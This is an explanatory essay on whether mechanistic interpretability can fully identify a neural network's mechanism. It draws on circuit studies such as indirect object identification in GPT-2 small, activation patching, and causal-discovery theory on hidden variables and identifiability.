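# Can interpretability establish that a neural network's mechanism has been fully identified?

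## What would it mean to identify a network's mechanism fully?

Developers design how a neural network learns, but the learning process sets its parameters, and nobody writes down the procedure that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by recovering this procedure, which researchers call the network's *mechanism*. A mechanism consists of the internal variables and steps that produce a behaviour, including both what the network computes and where.

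A network does not always use the procedure a person would expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone guessing from the network's correct answers alone would probably have missed this method, because different procedures can give the same answers. A proposed mechanism therefore needs evidence from inside the network, and it is hard to know when that evidence is enough.

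### Components, features and circuits

A network is a graph of components that pass numbers to one another. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the text arrives as *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and an embedding step turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum of all these outputs as a shared channel, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to. A last step converts the final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. The numbers that components compute on a particular input are their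 *activations*.

An investigator can read every activation in a neural network and overwrite any of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can do this with a brain, an economy or the weather. In one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But a list of several billion multiplications explains nothing to a person, even if it predicts every output exactly. An explanation needs fewer variables, each with some meaning, and an account of how one leads to the next. Someone has to choose those variables, because they are not labelled in the network.

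Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a network's architectural parts are not its natural units. Researchers therefore often look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction across many neurons. The structure of the residual stream is little help in choosing these directions. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

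A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, neurons or features, depending on the study.

### Changing a network to see what matters

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it, which means setting an internal variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a component's information. The simplest kind sets the component's output to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual average, so other studies insert that average instead. A third option is to insert the component's value on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for this last method because zeros and averages can both push a network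 into states far from any that real inputs produce.

Inserting a value from another input is also called *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The investigator first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each component shows where the information travels. Patching between these two prompts does not reveal components that respond the same way to both, such as those that detect English. To find those, an investigator would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

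The direction of the patch also matters. Copying the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original value was *necessary* for the answer "Rome". Copying the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore "Rome". Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B. If the model needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no visible effect. An investigator who runs only one test can therefore miss a component that takes part in the computation.

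### The indirect object identification task

Much of the later evidence comes from one small task. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, performs it. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

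A simple algorithm can do the task. It finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching individual paths between heads, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that they believe carries out this algorithm. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass that signal on and steer attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other heads in the circuit support these heads, act as backups for them, or make the right answer less likely.

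To check the circuit, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the clue that one name always occurs twice. The remaining circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, measured as the gap between the two names' logits. This kind of agreement between a circuit and the whole network is called *faithfulness*.

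### Where and what

The IOI account makes two claims, one about where the computation happens (in these 26 heads) and one about what the heads compute (the algorithm of finding, removing and copying names). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats every mechanistic explanation as a pair of this kind, made up of a circuit and a mapping that translates the circuit's activations into the variables of an algorithm. For a network that recognises rectangles, the mapping might assign one group of neurons to edges and another to right angles, with a final component that checks for four right angles.

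Which components matter and what each one does are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Ablating a head can show that it matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. For example, the IOI circuit includes two *induction heads*, a known type of head that continues a repeated pattern by copying whatever followed it last time. In this circuit, however, their output marks the position of the repeated name. Someone who found these heads by ablation and relied on the standard description would have identified the right components but misdescribed their role in the circuit.

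Researchers can start with either the circuit or the algorithm. In what Méloux and colleagues call the *where-then-what* approach, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its parts, which they may misread. Wang and colleagues worked roughly this way. In the *what-then-where* approach, researchers choose a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that match its variables, meaning that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing its counterpart in the network. This relation is called causal abstraction. Researchers can test only the algorithms that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing them.

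### When evidence leaves only one answer

The relevant statistical concept is *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949 to distinguish ignorance that more data would remove from ignorance that would remain even with infinite data.

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −5 and 15. Being told the sum again doesn't narrow the possibilities, so neither number is identifiable from the sum. Ordinary regression has the same problem when two explanatory variables are perfectly correlated, because the data can determine their combined effect but not how much each contributes. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, lists this among the common causes of identification failure.

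*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability broadly enough to cover cases like this, which fall outside conventional statistical models. For each possible situation *S*, let λ(*S*) be what we observe and θ(*S*) be what we want to know. Then θ is identifiable at an observation ℓ if every situation with λ(*S*) = ℓ has the same θ(*S*). In the example, *S* is a pair of numbers, λ(*S*) is their sum and θ(*S*) is the first number. The pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6) both sum to 10 but have different first numbers, so θ is not identifiable at 10.

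All the pairs that add up to 10 form an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Whichever pair is the true one, the average of the two numbers is 5 and at least one of them is 5 or more. Assumptions can shrink the class. Nine ordered pairs remain if we assume both numbers are whole and positive, and only one remains if we assume they are equal.

New kinds of evidence also help rule out candidates. If the investigator can set the first number to zero, the new total is the second number, which solves the puzzle. The ability to intervene like this is the main reason for optimism about networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small noisy networks whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input. In one network the signal passes through every other unit, and in the other it runs along a single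 path. Trials that only set the input and read the output cannot tell them apart, however many are run. Recording one interior unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four. Identifiability therefore depends on what the investigator measures and changes, and anyone who claims to have identified a mechanism should state both.

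### Three meanings of "fully identified"

A claim that a network's mechanism has been fully identified can mean that no other explanation fits the evidence (*uniqueness*), that the explanation includes everything that contributes to the behaviour (*completeness*), or that it holds on all inputs, not only those tested (*scope*). In published claims, the intended meaning is not always clear.

Two explanations can conflict only if they explain the same thing in the same terms. For example, "it picks the name that occurs once" and a list of 26 attention heads can both be true. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

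A toy network shows that the three properties don't always occur together. It receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. Part P outputs three times *a*. Part Q outputs *a*. Part R outputs −4 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. The network adds the three outputs and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero.

| *a* | *b* | P | Q | R | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
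| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0 | no |

An investigator who tests only inputs with *b* = 0 might ask which single part supplies at least 70% of the total. Only P does, with three quarters, so the answer is unique. But it is incomplete, because Q supplies the rest. It also fails when both inputs are 1, since P still outputs 3 but the network outputs "no".

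A second investigator runs the same tests and reports that P and Q each pass *a* on, whatever *b* is. This account is complete on the tested inputs, because R contributes nothing there. It is not unique, because "P and Q pass *a* on only when *b* is 0" fits the same tests equally well. It also does not extend to the last row of the table, where it wrongly predicts a "yes".

A third investigator tests all four inputs and finds that P and R, with Q set to zero, always give the right answer. That account has full scope, but it leaves out Q, which adds to the total whenever *a* is 1. It is also not the only account that works, since Q and R without P always give the right answer too.

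All three problems occur in real networks. On uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues found that tens of thousands of explanations of one tiny network passed the field's usual tests, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. An ablation result does not rule out such alternatives. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it supports the claim that intervening on a component changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the component is *the* mechanism.

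Completeness was hard to achieve even in the careful IOI study. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also left the MLP layers running throughout. Disabling any one of the layers after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore rely on components that the account does not explain.

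Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt used to obtain them. Wang and colleagues tested their own account on passages that mention both names twice, with an extra sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift. Their algorithm removes repeated names, so here it would remove both and have nothing to output. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" in about three quarters of these passages, though its error rate was 23%, compared with less than 1% on ordinary IOI sentences. The S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences Wang and colleagues used to derive the circuit.

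## What can experiments reveal about causes when some variables are hidden?

Ablation and patching are experiments on causes, and statisticians studied what such experiments can establish long before anyone ran them on neural networks. Their field, *causal discovery*, is the study of how to work out which variables influence which others, often when only some of them have been measured. An unmeasured variable that takes part in the process is called a *hidden variable*. The theory applies to drug trials and gene studies as much as to networks. The next section covers what counts as hidden in a network.

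### Causal graphs and conditional independence

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a *parent* of Y and Y is a *child* of X. A fixed rule determines each variable's value from the values of its parents, usually with some random noise.

Different graphs produce different patterns of *conditional independence* in the data. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, and conditionally independent given a third if this holds among cases with the same value of the third. In the chain X → Y → W, where X influences Y and Y influences W, X and W are correlated, but among cases with the same Y, knowing X gives no further information about W. The opposite happens with a *collider*, a variable that two arrows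 point to. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer can both wet a pavement. Knowing whether it rained normally gives no information about whether the sprinkler was on, but if the pavement is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been on.

Observational data cannot always show which causal graph is true, however much of it there is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in which each unit of X adds *b* units to Y and each unit of Y adds *c* units to W. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this chain, X → Y → W, can produce exactly the same data as the reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W. An experiment that raises X by one unit would raise W by *b* × *c* units in the first graph and leave W unchanged in the other two.

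Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. Two graphs without hidden variables are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two parents are not directly connected. Ni's three graphs are Markov equivalent because they all connect X to Y and Y to W, and none has a collider.

Knowing the order of events removes this ambiguity if nothing is hidden. When X comes before Y and Y before W, only the chain is possible, because causes come before their effects. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) shows that observation can in principle distinguish any two graphs that fit the same known order and have no hidden variables. The components of a neural network compute in a known order, so hidden variables are the more serious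 problem there.

### Ancestral graphs and the FCI algorithm

A correlation between X and Y may arise because one influences the other or because a hidden variable influences both. To allow for hidden common causes, statisticians use a *maximal ancestral graph* (MAG), which shows only the measured variables but has two-headed arrows as well as ordinary ones. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) explains that every causal graph with hidden variables has exactly one MAG, which records the conditional independences and causal relations among the measured variables. An ordinary arrow in a MAG means that one variable influences another directly or through intermediate steps, so the graph does not show any hidden variables in between.

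MAGs can be Markov equivalent too. A *partial ancestral graph* (PAG) summarises an equivalence class of MAGs. Each end of an edge in the PAG has an arrowhead or a tail if every MAG in the class has that same mark there, and a circle if they differ. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, 2026) lists the four main kinds of edge.

| Edge | Meaning |
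|---|---|
| X → Y | X influences Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | neither influences the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not influence X, but X may influence Y or they may share a hidden cause |
| X o–o Y | the data leave the relation open |

The standard method for finding a PAG from data is the *Fast Causal Inference* (FCI) algorithm. We can follow it by hand in the pavement example if we add a fourth variable for whether people slip. FCI starts by connecting every pair of variables with an edge that has circles at both ends. It then removes the edge between any two variables that are independent, or that become independent given some of the others. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so FCI removes the edge between them. Rain and slipping are independent once we know whether the pavement is wet, and so are the sprinkler and slipping, so FCI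 removes those edges too. The only remaining edges connect wetness to each of the other three variables.

Next, FCI looks for colliders. Rain and the sprinkler were independent without taking wetness into account, so wetness must be a collider between them, and both edges get an arrowhead at wetness. Finally, FCI applies a list of rules to infer more edge marks from what it has found so far. Wetness cannot also be a collider between rain and slipping, because then knowing about wetness would have made them dependent. The edge between wetness and slipping must therefore have a tail at wetness, which gives wetness → slipping. The circles at rain and the sprinkler remain, because the data don't settle whether, for example, rain wets the pavement or a hidden variable causes both rain and wetness.

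Observation can sometimes establish a cause even when some variables may be hidden. Zhang proved that, with perfect information about independence, a list of rules finds every arrowhead and tail that all members of the class share. The original rules already found all the arrowheads, and Zhang added rules that find the remaining tails.

These conclusions depend on an assumption called *faithfulness* in causal discovery, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. It requires every independence in the data to come from the graph's structure, not from coincidence. If X raises Y along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, the effects cancel, so X and Y look independent and FCI removes an edge that it should keep. Ni adds that in real samples the relevant associations must also be well above zero, because a near-cancellation is hard to tell from an exact one.

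### What intervening adds

When only two variables are measured, there are no others to condition on, so FCI can determine very little about how they are causally related. Suppose half the patients in a clinic choose to take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 20% of the others. The drug may cause recovery, healthier patients may be choosing the drug and would recover anyway, or both may be true. The table gives made-up numbers for each case. In the second and third cases, the healthier half of the patients take the drug.

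| True structure | Recovery by patients' own choice (drug / no drug) | Recovery when a trial assigns treatment (drug / no drug) |
|---|---|---|
| The drug causes recovery | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Health causes both | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| The drug and health both matter | 80% / 20% | 65% / 35% |

The middle column is the same for all three, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. Random assignment does, because the treatment then doesn't depend on the patient's health. Statisticians write the result as P(Y | *do*(X = *x*)), the distribution of Y when the experimenter sets X to *x*. This can differ from P(Y | X = *x*), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be *x*.

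Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection*. Intervening on a cause changes how often the effect occurs but not the relation between the two. If two variables only share a hidden cause, intervening on one changes the relation between them but not how often the other occurs overall. Investigators need both columns of the table because the trial result in the last row, 65% and 35%, could come from a drug that acts alone. Only the comparison with 80% and 20% shows that something else is also involved.

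Intervening can still mislead if some cases drop out afterwards. Zhang borrows an example of a randomised trial of a drug that does nothing except cause unpleasant side effects, which are worst in sick patients. Many of the sick patients on the drug leave the trial, so those who stay are healthier than the control group and recover faster. Luo and colleagues show that this kind of selection can produce the same changes under intervention as a real effect.

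### The most that experiments can reveal

Ansanelli and colleagues asked what would remain unknown if the investigator could do every possible experiment on the measured variables. They consider a very informative procedure called *Observe&Do*. For each variable in turn, the experimenter records the value it takes naturally and then forces it to a chosen value, which may be different. In the drug trial, this would mean asking patients whether they want the drug before assigning it at random. In the last row of the table, patients who wanted the drug would recover 80% of the time with it and 50% without it, while the others would recover 50% with it and 20% without it.

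Even this leaves some causal structures indistinguishable. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that experiments can tell two structures apart if and only if the structures have different *mDAGs*, or marginalised directed acyclic graphs. An mDAG contains only the measured variables, with arrows between them and markings that show which groups of them share a hidden common cause. The statistician Robin Evans introduced mDAGs in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014).

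Two steps turn a causal graph with hidden variables into its mDAG.

1. If a hidden variable has parents, draw an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children, then delete the arrows that lead into it. The hidden variable remains as a possible common cause of its children, but nothing influences it any more.
2. If one hidden variable's children are all children of another hidden variable too, delete the first.

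The first step works because a hidden variable's value is determined by its parents' values and some noise. If its children receive the parents' values directly and share that same noise, their values can be computed without the hidden variable. The second step works because a hidden variable may take any number of values, so the one with more children can also carry the other's information. A hidden variable with only one child can be removed too, since it acts like that child's own noise.

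In the chain X → M → Y, where M is hidden, the first step adds an arrow from X to Y and removes the one from X to M. M now influences only Y, so it counts as noise and is removed, leaving X → Y. Suppose M copies X correctly 90% of the time and Y copies M correctly 90% of the time. Y then matches X in 82% of cases, because either both copies are right (81%) or two errors cancel out (1%). A direct arrow from X to Y with an 18% error rate gives the same result in every observation of X and Y and in every experiment on them.

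The same argument applies to a chain of fifty hidden steps, or to several parallel hidden paths. An investigator who can only measure and set X and Y can establish that X influences Y, but cannot determine how many steps lie between them or what those steps compute. To learn about M, the investigator has to measure it, as He and colleagues did when they recorded interior units of their two small networks.

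Experiments can partly detect a hidden intermediate if it has several children. Suppose X influences a hidden variable M, which influences both Y and Z. The mDAG then has arrows from X to Y and from X to Z, and it marks Y and Z as sharing a hidden cause. If M adds some noise of its own, experiments can reveal that shared cause, but not that X acts through it, because X might influence Y and Z directly while something unrelated to X also influences both.

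The groups in an mDAG matter because a common cause of three variables differs from three common causes that each affect two of them. Suppose A, B and C are coins that each land heads half the time but always agree. One hidden variable that all three copy would explain this, but hidden variables shared only by pairs could not. A can always match C only if it doesn't depend on the cause it shares with B, and it can always match B only if it doesn't depend on the cause it shares with C, so neither cause could make A vary. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that graphs whose edges join only two variables, such as MAGs, can't represent this distinction.

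The proof that different mDAGs are always distinguishable uses the same idea. If two mDAGs differ, one has an arrow or a group that the other lacks. If the difference is an arrow from A to B, Ansanelli and colleagues describe data in which B changes when the experimenter changes A and holds the other measured variables fixed. If it is a group, they describe data in which all the variables in the group agree perfectly. Only the mDAG with the arrow or group can produce such data.

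### How much experimenting is enough?

Observe&Do is rarely practical, since most trials don't record what patients would have chosen. Ansanelli and colleagues show that a simpler procedure can tell apart exactly the same structures. The experimenter divides the cases into groups, intervenes on a different set of variables in each group, and observes only the others. The result holds even if the experimenter can force each variable to only one value, as when researchers can ask smokers to stop but cannot ethically ask anyone to start.

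Researchers have to compare the results of the different experiments. Evans had concluded that some structures with different mDAGs were indistinguishable under these simpler interventions. Ansanelli and colleagues reply that Evans had considered each experiment separately. In their example, three variables, A, B and C, always agree under observation, and B and C still agree when the experimenter sets A. A hidden variable that all three copy explains both findings. In the rival structure, A influences B, and hidden causes affect only pairs of variables. This structure can produce either finding alone, but no single version of it can produce both. For all three variables to agree under observation, B has to copy A, and then setting A breaks the agreement between B and C.

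The simpler procedure is still demanding because it covers every subset of the measured variables. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10⁴³. Ansanelli and colleagues leave open whether a weaker procedure could distinguish as much. The number of possible answers also grows quickly. When the order of the variables is known, there are four mDAGs for two variables, 72 for three and 7,232 for four.

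Even with all this evidence, an investigator's data may fit two structures that Carey and colleagues count as distinguishable, because their definition requires only that at least one possible set of data would rule one of them out. For instance, if no measured variable ever depends on any other, the data fit every structure, because an arrow may have no effect.

If a causal structure fits the data, it will still fit after we add an arrow or a hidden common cause. Experiments can therefore show that a proposed structure is too simple, but not that it is complete, because a richer structure with some very weak or inactive connections would also fit. Rejecting the richer structure requires an additional principle, such as faithfulness or a preference for simplicity.

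### Limits of the theorem

Ansanelli and colleagues prove their theorem for variables with finitely many values, in systems without feedback loops where the order of the measured variables is known. Carey and colleagues extend it to continuous variables and to data that have undergone selection. Their version also covers measured variables that are determined by their parents without noise, which is relevant to neural networks because their computations are normally deterministic.

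The hidden variables, by contrast, can take any number of values and combine their inputs in any way. An investigator who knows more, such as how many values the hidden variables can take or that all the relations are linear, may be able to rule out structures that the theorem leaves in the same class. A later section discusses which assumptions of this kind are reasonable for networks.

The theorem also assumes that when the experimenter sets a variable, all of its children receive the same new value. An *edge intervention* sends different values to different children. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit is an edge intervention, because it changes what one head sends to another without changing what the first head sends elsewhere. Ansanelli and colleagues believe that edge interventions on measured variables would not distinguish structures with the same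 mDAG, but have not proved it. The one known exception to the theorem is when the hidden variables are quantum systems, in which case even passive observation can distinguish some structures that share an mDAG.

### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, *association*, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. The second, *intervention*, concerns the effect of an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third, *counterfactual*, concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. If I took aspirin and my headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin?

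Complete answers at one level also provide the answers at the levels below, but the reverse is not generally true. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the reverse usually fails. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual questions open. The drug table shows the gap between the first two levels, since three structures produce identical observations but different trial results.

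Despite this gap, FCI can conclude from observation alone that a wet pavement makes people slip, but only because it assumes faithfulness, which excludes the other models that fit the same data. According to Ni, observation alone identifies every arrow under a different set of assumptions, namely that all the relations are linear, none of the noise is normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes.

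A second drug trial shows that the results of an intervention can leave counterfactuals undetermined. Half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm the half who would otherwise have recovered. Both explanations predict the same trial results, but they differ on what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and stayed ill. That patient would still have stayed ill under the first explanation but would have recovered under the second.

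Observe&Do reaches part of the third level. Because it records what patients would have chosen, it shows how those who wanted the drug do without it, which answers a counterfactual question about a group. It cannot compare the two outcomes for one patient, since nobody can both give and withhold the drug in the same case. An investigator can make this comparison in a neural network by running the same input twice and intervening in only one of the runs. Even this comparison does not reveal M if M is hidden. X → M → Y and a direct arrow from X to Y can give the same value of Y for every value of X in every case, so all counterfactual questions about X and Y also have the same answers under both.

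## Every activation can be read, so what is hidden in a neural network?

In a drug trial, a variable is hidden because nobody recorded it. A neural network seems to have no such variables, since its weights are stored in a file and an investigator can save every activation from every run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes out such a graph for a small network. The input X determines the first layer's activations, H₁ = f₁(X), which determine the second layer's, H₂ = f₂(H₁), which determine the output, Y = f₃(H₂). All three functions are known, so there are no causal links left to discover.

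Hidden variables appear when an explanation uses fewer variables than the network does. A network's "hidden layers", the layers between its input and output, are hidden in this sense only if nobody measures them.

In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues tested whether one attention head affects another directly by changing the first head's output and freezing the other heads, so that the change could not travel through them. But they let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" effect between two heads includes anything that passes through the MLP layers in between. The explanation had no variables for the MLP activations, although they were available. An arrow in an mDAG replaces a hidden intermediate step in the same way.

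Features are harder to measure than MLP layers because calculating a feature's value from the saved activations requires knowing the formula. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 5, and later layers use only their sum. An investigator who records 3 and 5 has all the data but may not know to add them, and a network with thousands of neurons has infinitely many possible combinations.

Researchers often look for these formulas with a *sparse autoencoder*, a model trained to rewrite each of a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features it finds depend on the size of the dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained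 on the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove it is absent, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size or dataset. No general theorem yet shows that the features found this way are a model's unique and complete internal variables.

### Two mechanisms for one function

Suppose a network flags a message as spam if it contains a link and comes from an unknown sender, or if it contains a banned word. An investigator has found features for the link (A), the unknown sender (B) and the banned word (C), each of which is 0 or 1. The output is Y = (A and B) or C. The network could compute this in at least two ways:

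- It computes M = A and B, then Y = M or C.
- It computes P = A or C and Q = B or C, then Y = P and Q.

| A | B | C | M | Y = M or C | P | Q | Y = P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
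| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any intervention on A, B and C puts them in one of these eight rows, and the two Y columns agree in every row. So no experiment on A, B and C can distinguish the two mechanisms. The mechanisms also have the same mDAG, with one arrow to Y from each of the three features, because hiding M, P and Q removes them from the graph.

Intervening on the intermediate steps does distinguish them. When A, B and C are all 0, forcing M to 1 makes Y = 1, but forcing P to 1 leaves Y = 0 because Q is still 0.

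To run this test, the investigator has to find M or P among the activations. The table shows what to look for, since M is 1 in only two rows while P and Q are each 1 in six. But a variable that matches M's column might not affect Y, because the network could compute "A and B" for some other purpose. The investigator still has to intervene on that variable to check.

Even if forcing M to 1 makes Y = 1, the network may have another route to that output. Suppose it computes M, P and Q, and flags the message if M is 1, C is 1, or P and Q are both 1. Its outputs match the table, and forcing M to 1 has the same effect as in the first mechanism. To detect the second route, the investigator can set A = B = 1 and C = 0, then force M to 0. The first mechanism now gives Y = 0, but the network with both routes gives Y = 1.

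Mueller calls this problem, in which two causes are each enough to produce the same effect, *overdetermination*.

The computation of M may also have hidden steps. For example, a network could compute "A and B" by checking whether either is missing and then reversing the answer. The investigator can keep looking for steps inside each arrow until the explanation reaches individual neurons. The wiring is known at that level, but there are too many variables for a person to follow.

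### How networks differ from the textbook case

Causal discovery usually assumes that each variable has its own random noise. A network normally has none, and all the variation in its activations comes from the input. This breaks causal discovery's faithfulness assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X even though Y influences Z. An algorithm that relies on faithfulness would delete the arrow from Y to Z. In a neural network, the whole input determines every activation, so such an algorithm could delete every arrow between internal variables.

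*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists two other ways faithfulness can fail. One is cancellation between paths, which the previous section described. The other is an exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs are fair coin flips, neither alone gives any information about the output.

*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) calls exact cancellation very rare, but partial cancellation occurs in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. If the component had added 10 to a logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 3.

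Some causal discovery methods are designed for deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several and finds that they recover only an equivalence class and don't allow for hidden common causes. Running them on recorded activations would therefore not solve the problem.

Determinism makes interventions easier to interpret, but it also removes a clue to hidden features. In the previous section, a hidden variable with several children could leave a trace if it added its own noise, but a hidden feature that is an exact function of the measured features adds none. If M fed two outputs instead of one, A and B would fully account for any agreement M created between the outputs. M would leave a trace only if it also depended on something unmeasured.

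#### The input affects everything

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) defines *causal sufficiency* as having no unobserved variable that influences more than one measured variable. In a network, the input influences every feature, so features can be correlated with each other and with the output even if none of them influences another. Investigators can record the input, but if they hold it fixed, the features no longer vary naturally.

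Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied how misleading these correlations can be. Researchers often select features whose activity is associated with a behaviour, then ablate them in the hope of changing it. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked afterwards as an illustration, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

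They also predicted the effects of many other ablations, using four combinations of model and autoencoder. Among the ablations that had any effect, predictions based on a regression of the output on the feature got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91–97%. The regression erred partly because it used each feature's value only at the last token, while the ablation also removed the feature at earlier positions.

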